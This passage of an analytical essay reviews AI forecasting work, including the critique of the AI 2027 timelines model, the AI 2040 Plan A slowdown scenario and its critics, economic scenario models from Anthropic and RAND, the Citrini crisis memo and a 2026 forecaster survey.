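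titotal also tested the model against the past. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, and that this effect would grow. Running their formula backwards implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was 3–30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this formula. In their example, halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The mistake had brought their median date forward by about nine months. The corrected formula can't fall below 1 in the past, so titotal had apparently found a symptom of the bug six months earlier.

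The team preferred the second version of the model, which appeared to be better grounded. It predicts when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that CFG also used, then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as working with large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic published a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it. The simulation instead used the forecasters' own estimates of the dates, which differed considerably from the curve.

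The published graph of time horizons had more embarrassing errors. Its caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, while the model used 10%. The graph showed the latest AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems. Its line hadn't come from the model, and was in effect a stylised curve that looked like a calculated one. Kokotajlo and Alexander nevertheless plotted new AI systems on versions of the graph and presented the match as evidence, though they called the evidence weak. When titotal pressed the point, Lifland plotted real runs of the model and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

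titotal's strongest argument is that many curves fit the same data. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and noted when they would reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

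| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slowly accelerating growth | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential for 2019–2025 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | Never | Never |

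titotal endorses none of these, and events have since made some of them less likely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected even the automated coder to lie in the future, so the top two curves were probably too fast. METR's long-run trend, with a doubling about every seven months, was too slow for a period in which horizons doubled every four. The recent data suit the third curve well, but the earlier table shows that they could also be the start of something steeper.

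### The replies, and what a flawed model is worth

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and apologised for the graph. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had revised the model before the critique appeared. In the new version, his median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but there was still roughly a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

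Part of the disagreement is about how to model factors that nobody has measured. titotal wants strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone acts on a model, and considers complicated models with few data points worse than simple ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that some of the most important factors have no good data yet, and that a modeller who leaves out AI's effect on research is in practice guessing that it is zero. They admitted that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's slower alternative less plausible.

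Their broader defence was that their model was the least bad available, and that publishing a flawed model is better than publishing none. The episode partly supports this, since titotal could find the problems only because the code was public, and a forecast based on intuition can't be checked that way. The team also used the criticism in its later model, which allows for uncertainty about how quickly the doublings shorten. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, though he still found the critique too dismissive of this kind of work.

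But the least bad model may still not be good enough for choosing a year. Within nine months of publication, corrections and new assumptions had moved this model's dates by several years. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that the original forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Such a warning would have helped at publication, since titotal's main complaint was that readers had taken the length of the research and the number of graphs as a sign of rigour.

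titotal was especially worried about people who base life decisions on such models, and recommended plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI. How much the flaws matter depends on the decision. A student who is thinking of leaving university in order to work on AI safety before 2027 needs a reliable date, and the six curves run from 2026 to never. A government that wants to know how it would respond to the theft of a superhuman programmer can play the project's war game in an afternoon, whatever year the theft might come.

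## AI 2040: a scenario written as a recommendation

After *AI 2027*, whose predictions held up fairly well in the first year, the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a long story about what governments ought to do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the team considers it plausible enough to aim for.

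The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and the winner offers China a deal.
2. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, take joint control of the supply of new ones and inspect each other's data centres.
3. AI companies publish how they train their systems, but not the finished systems.
4. By the mid-2030s the companies have AI about as capable as the best human experts. They stop there for several years and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.
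5. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AI systems are trustworthy, they hand over some of the powers of government, and superintelligence follows.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains the rule behind the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart America when doing so serves those interests. For example, the team assumes that China secretly keeps 1.5% of its chips. The team estimates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to become dangerous, which is one reason the story's slowdown lasts about ten years rather than fifty.

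### Asking what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes the team's method, which it calls "scenario scrutiny". Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for where the story stops making sense. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently.

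The team's best example comes from its own drafts, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. If the two presidents signed, each government would still have to decide whether to comply, and a country that secretly continued while the other stopped could gain a decisive lead. If neither could tell what was happening in the other's data centres, both would have reason to cheat and to expect cheating. The story stops being plausible at this point, because a robust agreement needs equipment for checking what AI chips are doing, and much of that equipment did not exist.

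The writers went back and added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story to develop the verification equipment. This matters outside the story too, because Alexander thinks the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. For a deal in 2029, work has to start in 2027 or 2028, probably before the election that is supposed to make the deal possible. A politician who had only heard "make a deal with China" would not know to start that early.

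The result of such a test depends on the story. The team also considers a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects OpenBrain's choice between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. But the team accepts that the law could work well in a story about criminals misusing AI. The team therefore treats a convincing story as a minimum requirement and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

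### Where Plan A might break

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks the same question about Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. During the slowdown, companies hold back their software but keep building data centres, so the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. If the deal collapses, all of that computing power becomes available for a race to superintelligence.

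Davidson cites the team's estimate that ten times the computing power makes the takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would last a year in 2030 would then last about 15 days in 2033 (365/5²) and 14 hours in 2040 (365/5⁴). On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo guessed that it would be only about three times as fast. The takeoff would then last 41 days in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040, which is still very little time for a government to react.

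The team's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, so that each can quickly destroy the other's. Davidson doubts that either would do so. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, if the United States cheated, China would have to attack knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return, and probably most of its modern industry. It would also fall further behind the United States. By Davidson's figures, China would have roughly half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the destruction, because each country would be left with its chips from before the deal.

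This is a serious gap, though Davidson remains sympathetic to the plan. He would start by restricting chips and letting software improve slowly, since governments could build data centres later but would hate to demolish them. He isn't sure this is safer. His criticism also shows the advantage of a detailed plan, because nobody could have found this problem in one that merely called for international cooperation.

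### Working back from a good future

Backcasting works backward from a desired future to the present. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress.

The organisers split the participants into two groups and gave each a happy scenario for 2045. In Rising Choir, an AI tool gathers public opinion and lets billions of people vote directly on everything from local rules to treaties. In The Singularis, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them, and everyone works about ten hours a week. Each group imagined it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how its scenario came about, and a journalist interviewed its spokesperson.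 Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, on lost jobs, investment bubbles and monopolies, and the groups then revised their accounts.

The Singularis group found a believable path in which patients with chronic diseases ask for AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the treatments gradually give people abilities nobody had before. This led the group to ask where treatment ends and enhancement begins, a question regulators could face much sooner than 2045. The Rising Choir group instead spent much of its morning disputing the scenario. It doubted, for example, that the world economy could grow twentyfold by 2045, which would take about 16% growth a year for twenty years.

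In the afternoon both groups argued less about the assumptions and more about institutions and regulation. The history may have helped, as Lempert and colleagues suggest, but the participants had also had a morning to get used to their scenarios. No group skipped the history, so the workshop could not measure its effect, and the organisers recommend a design that could.

The Plan A team had a good ending in mind but wrote forwards from the present, so it had to decide what China would do in 2031. People who use backcasting, which means working backwards from the ending, can more easily overlook someone who would block the path. But backcasting is better for questioning the destination, especially if participants compare several. Lempert and colleagues expect people to disagree about utopia, and they look for early steps that suit many versions of it. The Plan A team worked out one main route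 in detail, which ends with a transfer of power to AI that even some of the plan's admirers find too quick.

### Who decides what China does

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The team answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it is very hard to design a coherent one. While writing, its members often found that ideas they liked contradicted some other part of the plan.

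That is a good answer to the charge that writers can make anything happen, but a consistent story can still be biased. The blogger 1a3orn gives an example in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban such AI, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts one too. The story would be just as consistent if he had refused, and the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes. 1a3orn can't tell whether the writers predict wise decisions or merely hope for them.

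Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this kind of bargaining would be better than the present situation. He may be right, but the writers still chose which governments conceded. One remedy is to have other people play the governments in the war games the team already runs, where each player follows the incentives of an assigned role. If the dispute ended in a ban in most games, that outcome would be more convincing than a ban the writers chose because they needed it.

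### A coherent plan that nobody adopts

A plan that passes this kind of scrutiny can still be politically impossible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms that most attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040* can skip the American half of this problem because its rule is that America always chooses well.

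Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the AI 2040 team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and that he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Such a low probability would be damning for a forecast, but AI 2040 is a recommendation, so it matters more how much the plan would help. If the chance of catastrophe without the plan were 50%, a figure chosen for illustration, each percentage point added to the plan's chance of happening would lower the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points.

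The plan's value also depends on what happens if governments adopt only part of it. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right. That would be a serious weakness if the plan needed every step to succeed. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, thinks it is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, because verification and transparency would achieve a lot even without the rest. That is plausible, but Davidson's argument suggests that adopting other parts of the plan alone is dangerous. Governments that built the data centres but never agreed on a credible way to destroy them could end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

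### What to grade instead of the dates

According to Zvi, Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts for the team, calls the story an optimistic forecast. Ngo complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. The authors say they wish they had done better at this. They published a supplement that sorts their assumptions, but many readers will see only the story or its title.

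Even the year in the title is misleading. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems asked for time until 2100 to be sure they were safe, people should give it to them. Ngo suggested removing the dates. Zvi replies that critics would have mocked the team for leaving them out. A story about a race does need some dates, but a short table beside the story would help more than removing them, because the story's statements need different kinds of evidence.

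| In the story | Kind of statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Forecast | No deal and no superintelligence by the end of 2030 |
| The American president offers China a deal | Recommendation | Good reasons to think the deal would do harm |
| China accepts | Conditional forecast | China refuses a similar offer |
| Only 8% of Americans have paid work in 2036–37 | Conditional forecast | A similar deal, after which far more people keep their jobs |
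| Superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 | Storytelling | Nothing |

A recommendation can be right even if nobody follows it, so "AI 2040" will not have been wrong just because no president has offered China a deal by 2030. It would fail if critics found a flaw that nobody could fix, or if governments followed it and made things worse. It would also fail if superintelligence turned out to be many decades away, because people would then have given up a great deal under the restrictions for little benefit.

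Alexander reports that Kokotajlo wants the plan to serve as a "floor" that other proposals should improve on, so the project would succeed if someone came up with a better plan. Criticism and reflection can also improve the plan itself. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first.

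The scenario's influence is harder to judge. After it came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, but the timing alone doesn't show that the scenario led to the petition. It would be better evidence if a government began paying for verification equipment and cited the plan as its reason.

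Alexander also borrows an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. This is a sensible reason to write a plan early, but it allows supporters to wait indefinitely for the crisis. Zvi reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested a way to limit the wait. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown would agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and on a period in which to watch for them. If enough of the events happened, opponents would become more open to a slowdown, and if too few did, supporters would have to concede some ground. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, because people have crossed earlier red lines for AI with almost no hesitation.

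## Economic scenarios calculated from a model

In *AI 2040*, 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, but a reader can't easily work out how that figure would change if companies adopted AI half as fast. Economists can answer such questions by calculating their scenarios from a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this for the United States up to the start of 2030. It describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, without assigning them probabilities.

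The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models. The company has a commercial interest in what people expect AI to do to the economy, and some of the paper's inputs come from records of how people use Claude. However, the paper lists every assumption, so readers can check the results or replace the numbers with their own.

### From tasks to GDP

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. They assume AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up 62% of employment. The remaining occupations include electricians, cleaners and builders.

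The main equation gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

rise in TFP ≈ s × m × d × a

- s is labour's share of national income before AI, which they set at 60%.
- m is the share of people's work that AI can affect.
- d is how much of that work people actually use AI for.
- a is the saving each time, measured as a logarithm.

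In the substantial scenario, m is 30%, d is 40% and a is 0.45, so AI cuts the cost of a task by 36% (e^−0.45 ≈ 0.64). Productivity therefore rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. AI performs or assists with 12% of all work in this scenario, compared with about 1.4% in mid-2026.

GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than 3%, because AI makes it profitable to install more machines and computers. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital earns about 40% of income, this adds roughly another 5% to output.

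The equation doesn't distinguish between AI that assists a worker and AI that replaces one, but the difference greatly affects wages. Suppose a contract review costs $100 in wages and AI cuts the cost to $64, saving $36. If a lawyer does the review with AI's help, the $64 is still wages, but if AI does it alone, the $64 goes to the owners of the AI and the computers. In the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI works alone in three-quarters of cases and that one new task for people appears for every four it takes over. Labour's share of income in this scenario falls from 60% to 56%.

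Some cognitive workers then have to change occupation, which takes time. Korinek and colleagues estimate from past data that looking for a job in the other group is normally only 17% as effective as looking in one's own. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario, partly because many people would be trying to switch at once. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9% to 4.5%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
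|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving each time, as a logarithm (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's tasks that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
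| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

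In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it is a quarter smaller. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have anyway, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would protect the total income of cognitive workers. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people.

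### What the calculation adds, and what it can hide

A reader can trace the difference between any two of these scenarios to its causes. The productivity gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one because AI can affect 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times as large a share of that work, and each use saves 2.7 times as much. Someone who accepts the extreme scenario but expects adoption to reach only 20% can put that into the equation and get a productivity gain of about 5% instead of 14%. Readers can't adjust the Dallas Fed chart in this way because its lines are drawn freehand.

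Korinek and colleagues also put the public's expectations into the model. They asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Among those who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives about 10% for the "typical respondent", probably because it combines the median answer to each question, though few people may hold all of those views at once.

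Assumptions that are the same in all three scenarios are easier to overlook. For example, Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rent on capital increases the capital stock by 3%. If it increased the stock by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end up 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above it.

Anthropic's interactive version presents rising average wages in all three scenarios as a main finding, which depends on the 3% figure. The paper admits that this figure is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argues that companies can raise money for data centres around the world and build them in a year or two. That is reasonable, but a company that sells AI benefits from good news about wages, so readers should know how easily the result changes.

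Another such assumption is how quickly wages adjust, which affects how much of AI's impact appears as lower pay and how much as unemployment. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario fell immediately to the level at which firms would employ everyone, they would drop by 42%, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would end up slightly above their no-AI level, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

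The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, new government policies, rapid progress in robotics and any catastrophe AI might cause. According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and barely differ until after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were growing. An unrelated recession could hide those signs in GDP and employment figures. Surveys of how much work people do with AI would be less affected, and they measure one of the scenarios' assumptions directly.

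### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses a different model to compare two extreme scenarios over a longer period, 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work, so the number of people still limits growth. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and companies can run more of them as computing gets cheaper.

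Many of the model's inputs are unknown, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times, each time drawing those inputs at random from ranges he had chosen. The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points, but the median was 2.6.

The mean is higher than the median because a few simulations produced enormous growth. Suppose five simulations give gaps of 1, 2, 2.6, 4 and 9.4 points. The median is 2.6 and the mean is 3.8. If the largest gap were 19.4 points instead, the mean would rise to 5.8 and the median would stay the same.

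Compounding widens this difference between the average and a typical simulation. On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's, the figure Sytsma gives in his summary. But if Tool World grows by 2% a year and Agent World grows 2.6 percentage points faster, the median gap, Agent World's economy is only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years ((1.046/1.02)²⁰ ≈ 1.65).

The results also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The most influential input is the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can run, and the top of Sytsma's range is 1,000 times the bottom. He classes this input as "highly speculative" and the date when AI systems can start to multiply as "pure speculation". Because these inputs are so speculative, the share of simulations with a given result is not its probability. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations,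 but another economist could choose equally defensible ranges and get a different percentage.

Sytsma assumes that AI in Agent World is safe and does what people want, though he stresses that nobody has shown this to be achievable. He also assumes no mass unemployment or political unrest. His result is therefore an estimate of the benefits of autonomous AI if all goes well, and it can't show whether those benefits are worth the risk.

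Including the risk of catastrophe in the average wouldn't solve this problem. If AI in Agent World had a 10% chance of killing everybody before 2045, its average GDP would fall only from 3.6 to about 3.2 times Tool World's, and someone who compared the averages would still choose Agent World.

Sytsma instead asks how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for the lost output. Counting only the years to 2045, he gets between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how strongly a planner dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. He suggests that even a cautious valuation of safety could justify giving up the extra growth. But his model cannot be used to estimate how much safer Tool World would be, so anyone who uses these figures needs a separate estimate of that.

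### The assumptions that divide economists

The published growth forecasts mentioned earlier, which range from 0.1 to 30 extra percentage points a year, differ even more than these scenarios. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, whereas annual growth reaches 18% in Korinek's earlier scenarios. On an annual basis, the difference is more than 200-fold. AI Frontiers puts it at 25-fold because it divides an annual rate by a ten-year total.

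Much of this disagreement is about which tasks AI can do (m in the equation above). Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where anyone can tell whether the result is right, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He thinks AI will affect only about 5% of output. Korinek sees no such limit and expects AI to keep moving on to harder tasks.

Adoption, or d, explains another part of the difference between estimates. The OECD expects AI to add barely 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about a third of Goldman Sachs's median estimate, because its economists think regulation, licensing and legal liability will slow companies down. For example, a hospital might delay using software that reads scans better than a radiologist because it doesn't know who would be liable if the software missed a tumour.

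The largest growth forecasts usually depend on AI automating research. If inventions continue to depend on the number of human researchers, AI makes the economy permanently larger, but growth eventually returns to its old rate. If AI systems can do the research, the number of researchers can grow as fast as computing power.

The Anthropic and RAND models differ sharply on the effects of using AI in research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research budgets grow only in line with GDP. Sytsma lets AI systems join the research workforce directly. In simulations where they make up at least 90% of researchers, growth in 2045 is far higher in Agent World than in Tool World, though his report puts the gap at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points in different places. The two models differ partly because his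 covers a longer period, and new ideas take years to accumulate.

AI has recently produced proofs in mathematics, which doesn't require laboratories, but the need for experiments may continue to limit progress in fields such as drugs and materials. AI Frontiers recommends watching whether research output starts to grow with spending on computing instead of with the number of scientists.

Automating physical work could matter even more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do every job, including building more machines. In one of them, the long-run growth rate is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of production that comes from inputs people can keep adding to. If technology improves by 1% a year and α is 33%, roughly capital's share today, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines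 can replace all workers, only natural resources remain fixed. If those resources account for 5% of production, α is 95% and the same 1% improvement in technology makes the economy grow by 20% a year.

The formula can't predict whether or when machines will be able to do all this, but it shows that growth could exceed the Anthropic paper's extreme scenario, because the paper leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

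### A story that may have moved the stock market

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Companies replace office workers with AI, spend the savings on more AI and then lay off more people. The unemployed spend less and stop paying their mortgages, so the crisis spreads to shops and banks. The preface, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title, describes the work as "a scenario, not a prediction".

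The memo's figures don't come from an economic model, though they look as precise as those in the Anthropic paper. As a result, nobody can change one assumption and recalculate the 10.2%.

Unemployment is even higher in the paper's extreme scenario, at 11.9%, yet the economy booms. The paper and the memo differ mainly in how they treat demand. Citrini imagines "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computers but never reaches ordinary consumers. Korinek and colleagues state that their model excludes a slump in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses, so their results can't refute the memo.

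In a rough calculation that sets GDP without AI at 100, workers in the extreme scenario earn about 60 and owners of capital about 72. If workers spend everything they earn, total spending falls below 100, as Citrini's argument requires, only if owners neither spend nor invest about 45% of their income. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar objection from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued that owners usually spend or reinvest their profits and that lower prices leave other consumers with more to spend. Citadel also argued that mass automation would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

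The economist Paul Krugman largely agrees. He writes in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that he can't think of an industry whose disruption by new technology caused a general crisis. He accepts that this could happen if the losers have large debts and must cut their spending sharply, but sees no evidence of it. This possibility deserves more attention than he gives it, because cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31% in the extreme scenario, and many of them have mortgages.

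Lichtenberg also reports a partial defence of the memo based on the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The pause supports the claim that workers could miss out on the gains from AI, but not the claim that the economy would collapse, since Britain's economy kept growing.

Investors noticed the memo anyway. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that the social media post that launched it got 19 million views in a day. The Dow Jones index fell 800 points on the Monday after publication, and Krugman thinks the memo may have contributed. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

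The evidence for this is weak. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, he had announced new ones, and people feared an American attack on Iran. A better test would be whether shares in companies that the memo singled out, such as the food delivery firm DoorDash, fell further than shares in similar companies it didn't mention.

If the memo did move the market, it helped to cause a small part of what it described. World3's curves could influence governments but not the amount of copper in the ground, whereas share prices depend directly on what investors expect. Part of a story could also come true and prevent the rest. If frightened investors stopped funding AI companies, share prices would fall, but the companies would have less money to develop the systems that were supposed to replace office workers. Governments might also increase support for the unemployed,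 a response that Axios points out is missing from the memo.

A fall in share prices would therefore be poor evidence that the memo was right. Employment is a better test, because investors' fears affect it less directly. In the memo, the first wave of AI layoffs begins in early 2026, but in September Korinek and colleagues still described AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted.

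## Putting probabilities on scenarios: the 2026 survey of economists and forecasters

Korinek and colleagues calculated how different levels of AI progress could affect the American economy, but they gave no probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several hundred people to estimate the probability of each of three scenarios of AI progress, then to forecast growth and employment in each. The researchers work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, and include Philip Tetlock.

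### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, spending about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people invited, but this can't correct for any difference in interest in AI between the economists who responded and those invited.

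| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Software | AI can do half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
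| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters' | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| The public's | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

Real progress may not fit any column exactly. For example, AI might surpass every freelance programmer and still be unable to unload a dishwasher. Respondents therefore had to imagine a panel of experts choosing the best match at the end of 2030, and give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Unless scenarios tie, only one can be the most common choice, so the three probabilities should add up to 100%, whereas GO-Science's scenarios have no such rule.

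All the groups, including the AI experts (company employees and policy researchers combined), thought the rapid scenario was the least likely. But individual economists disagreed widely, with a quarter giving it a probability of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more.

The slow scenario already looks too slow for software. In that scenario, AI can do roughly day-long jobs at a 50% success rate in 2030. METR's time horizon reached 12 hours at that rate in February 2026, before the survey closed but after some respondents had answered in October 2025. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, and slow progress in robotics could still lead the panel to choose the slow scenario. In a related survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Different people answered the two surveys, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed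 their mind.

### What respondents expected for growth and work

The table gives each group's median forecasts. "Overall" forecasts take every scenario into account, and "rapid" forecasts assume the rapid scenario. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

| | Yearly growth 2025–29: overall | Rapid | Yearly growth 2045–49: overall | Rapid | Participation in 2050: overall | Rapid |
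|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| The public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The overall forecasts are close to recent growth, but the economists' 2.5% is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts for 2025–29 that Karger and colleagues collected.

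The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more surprising. In it, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, yet the median economist expects growth similar to that of the decades after the Second World War. The economists' most common explanation was that companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

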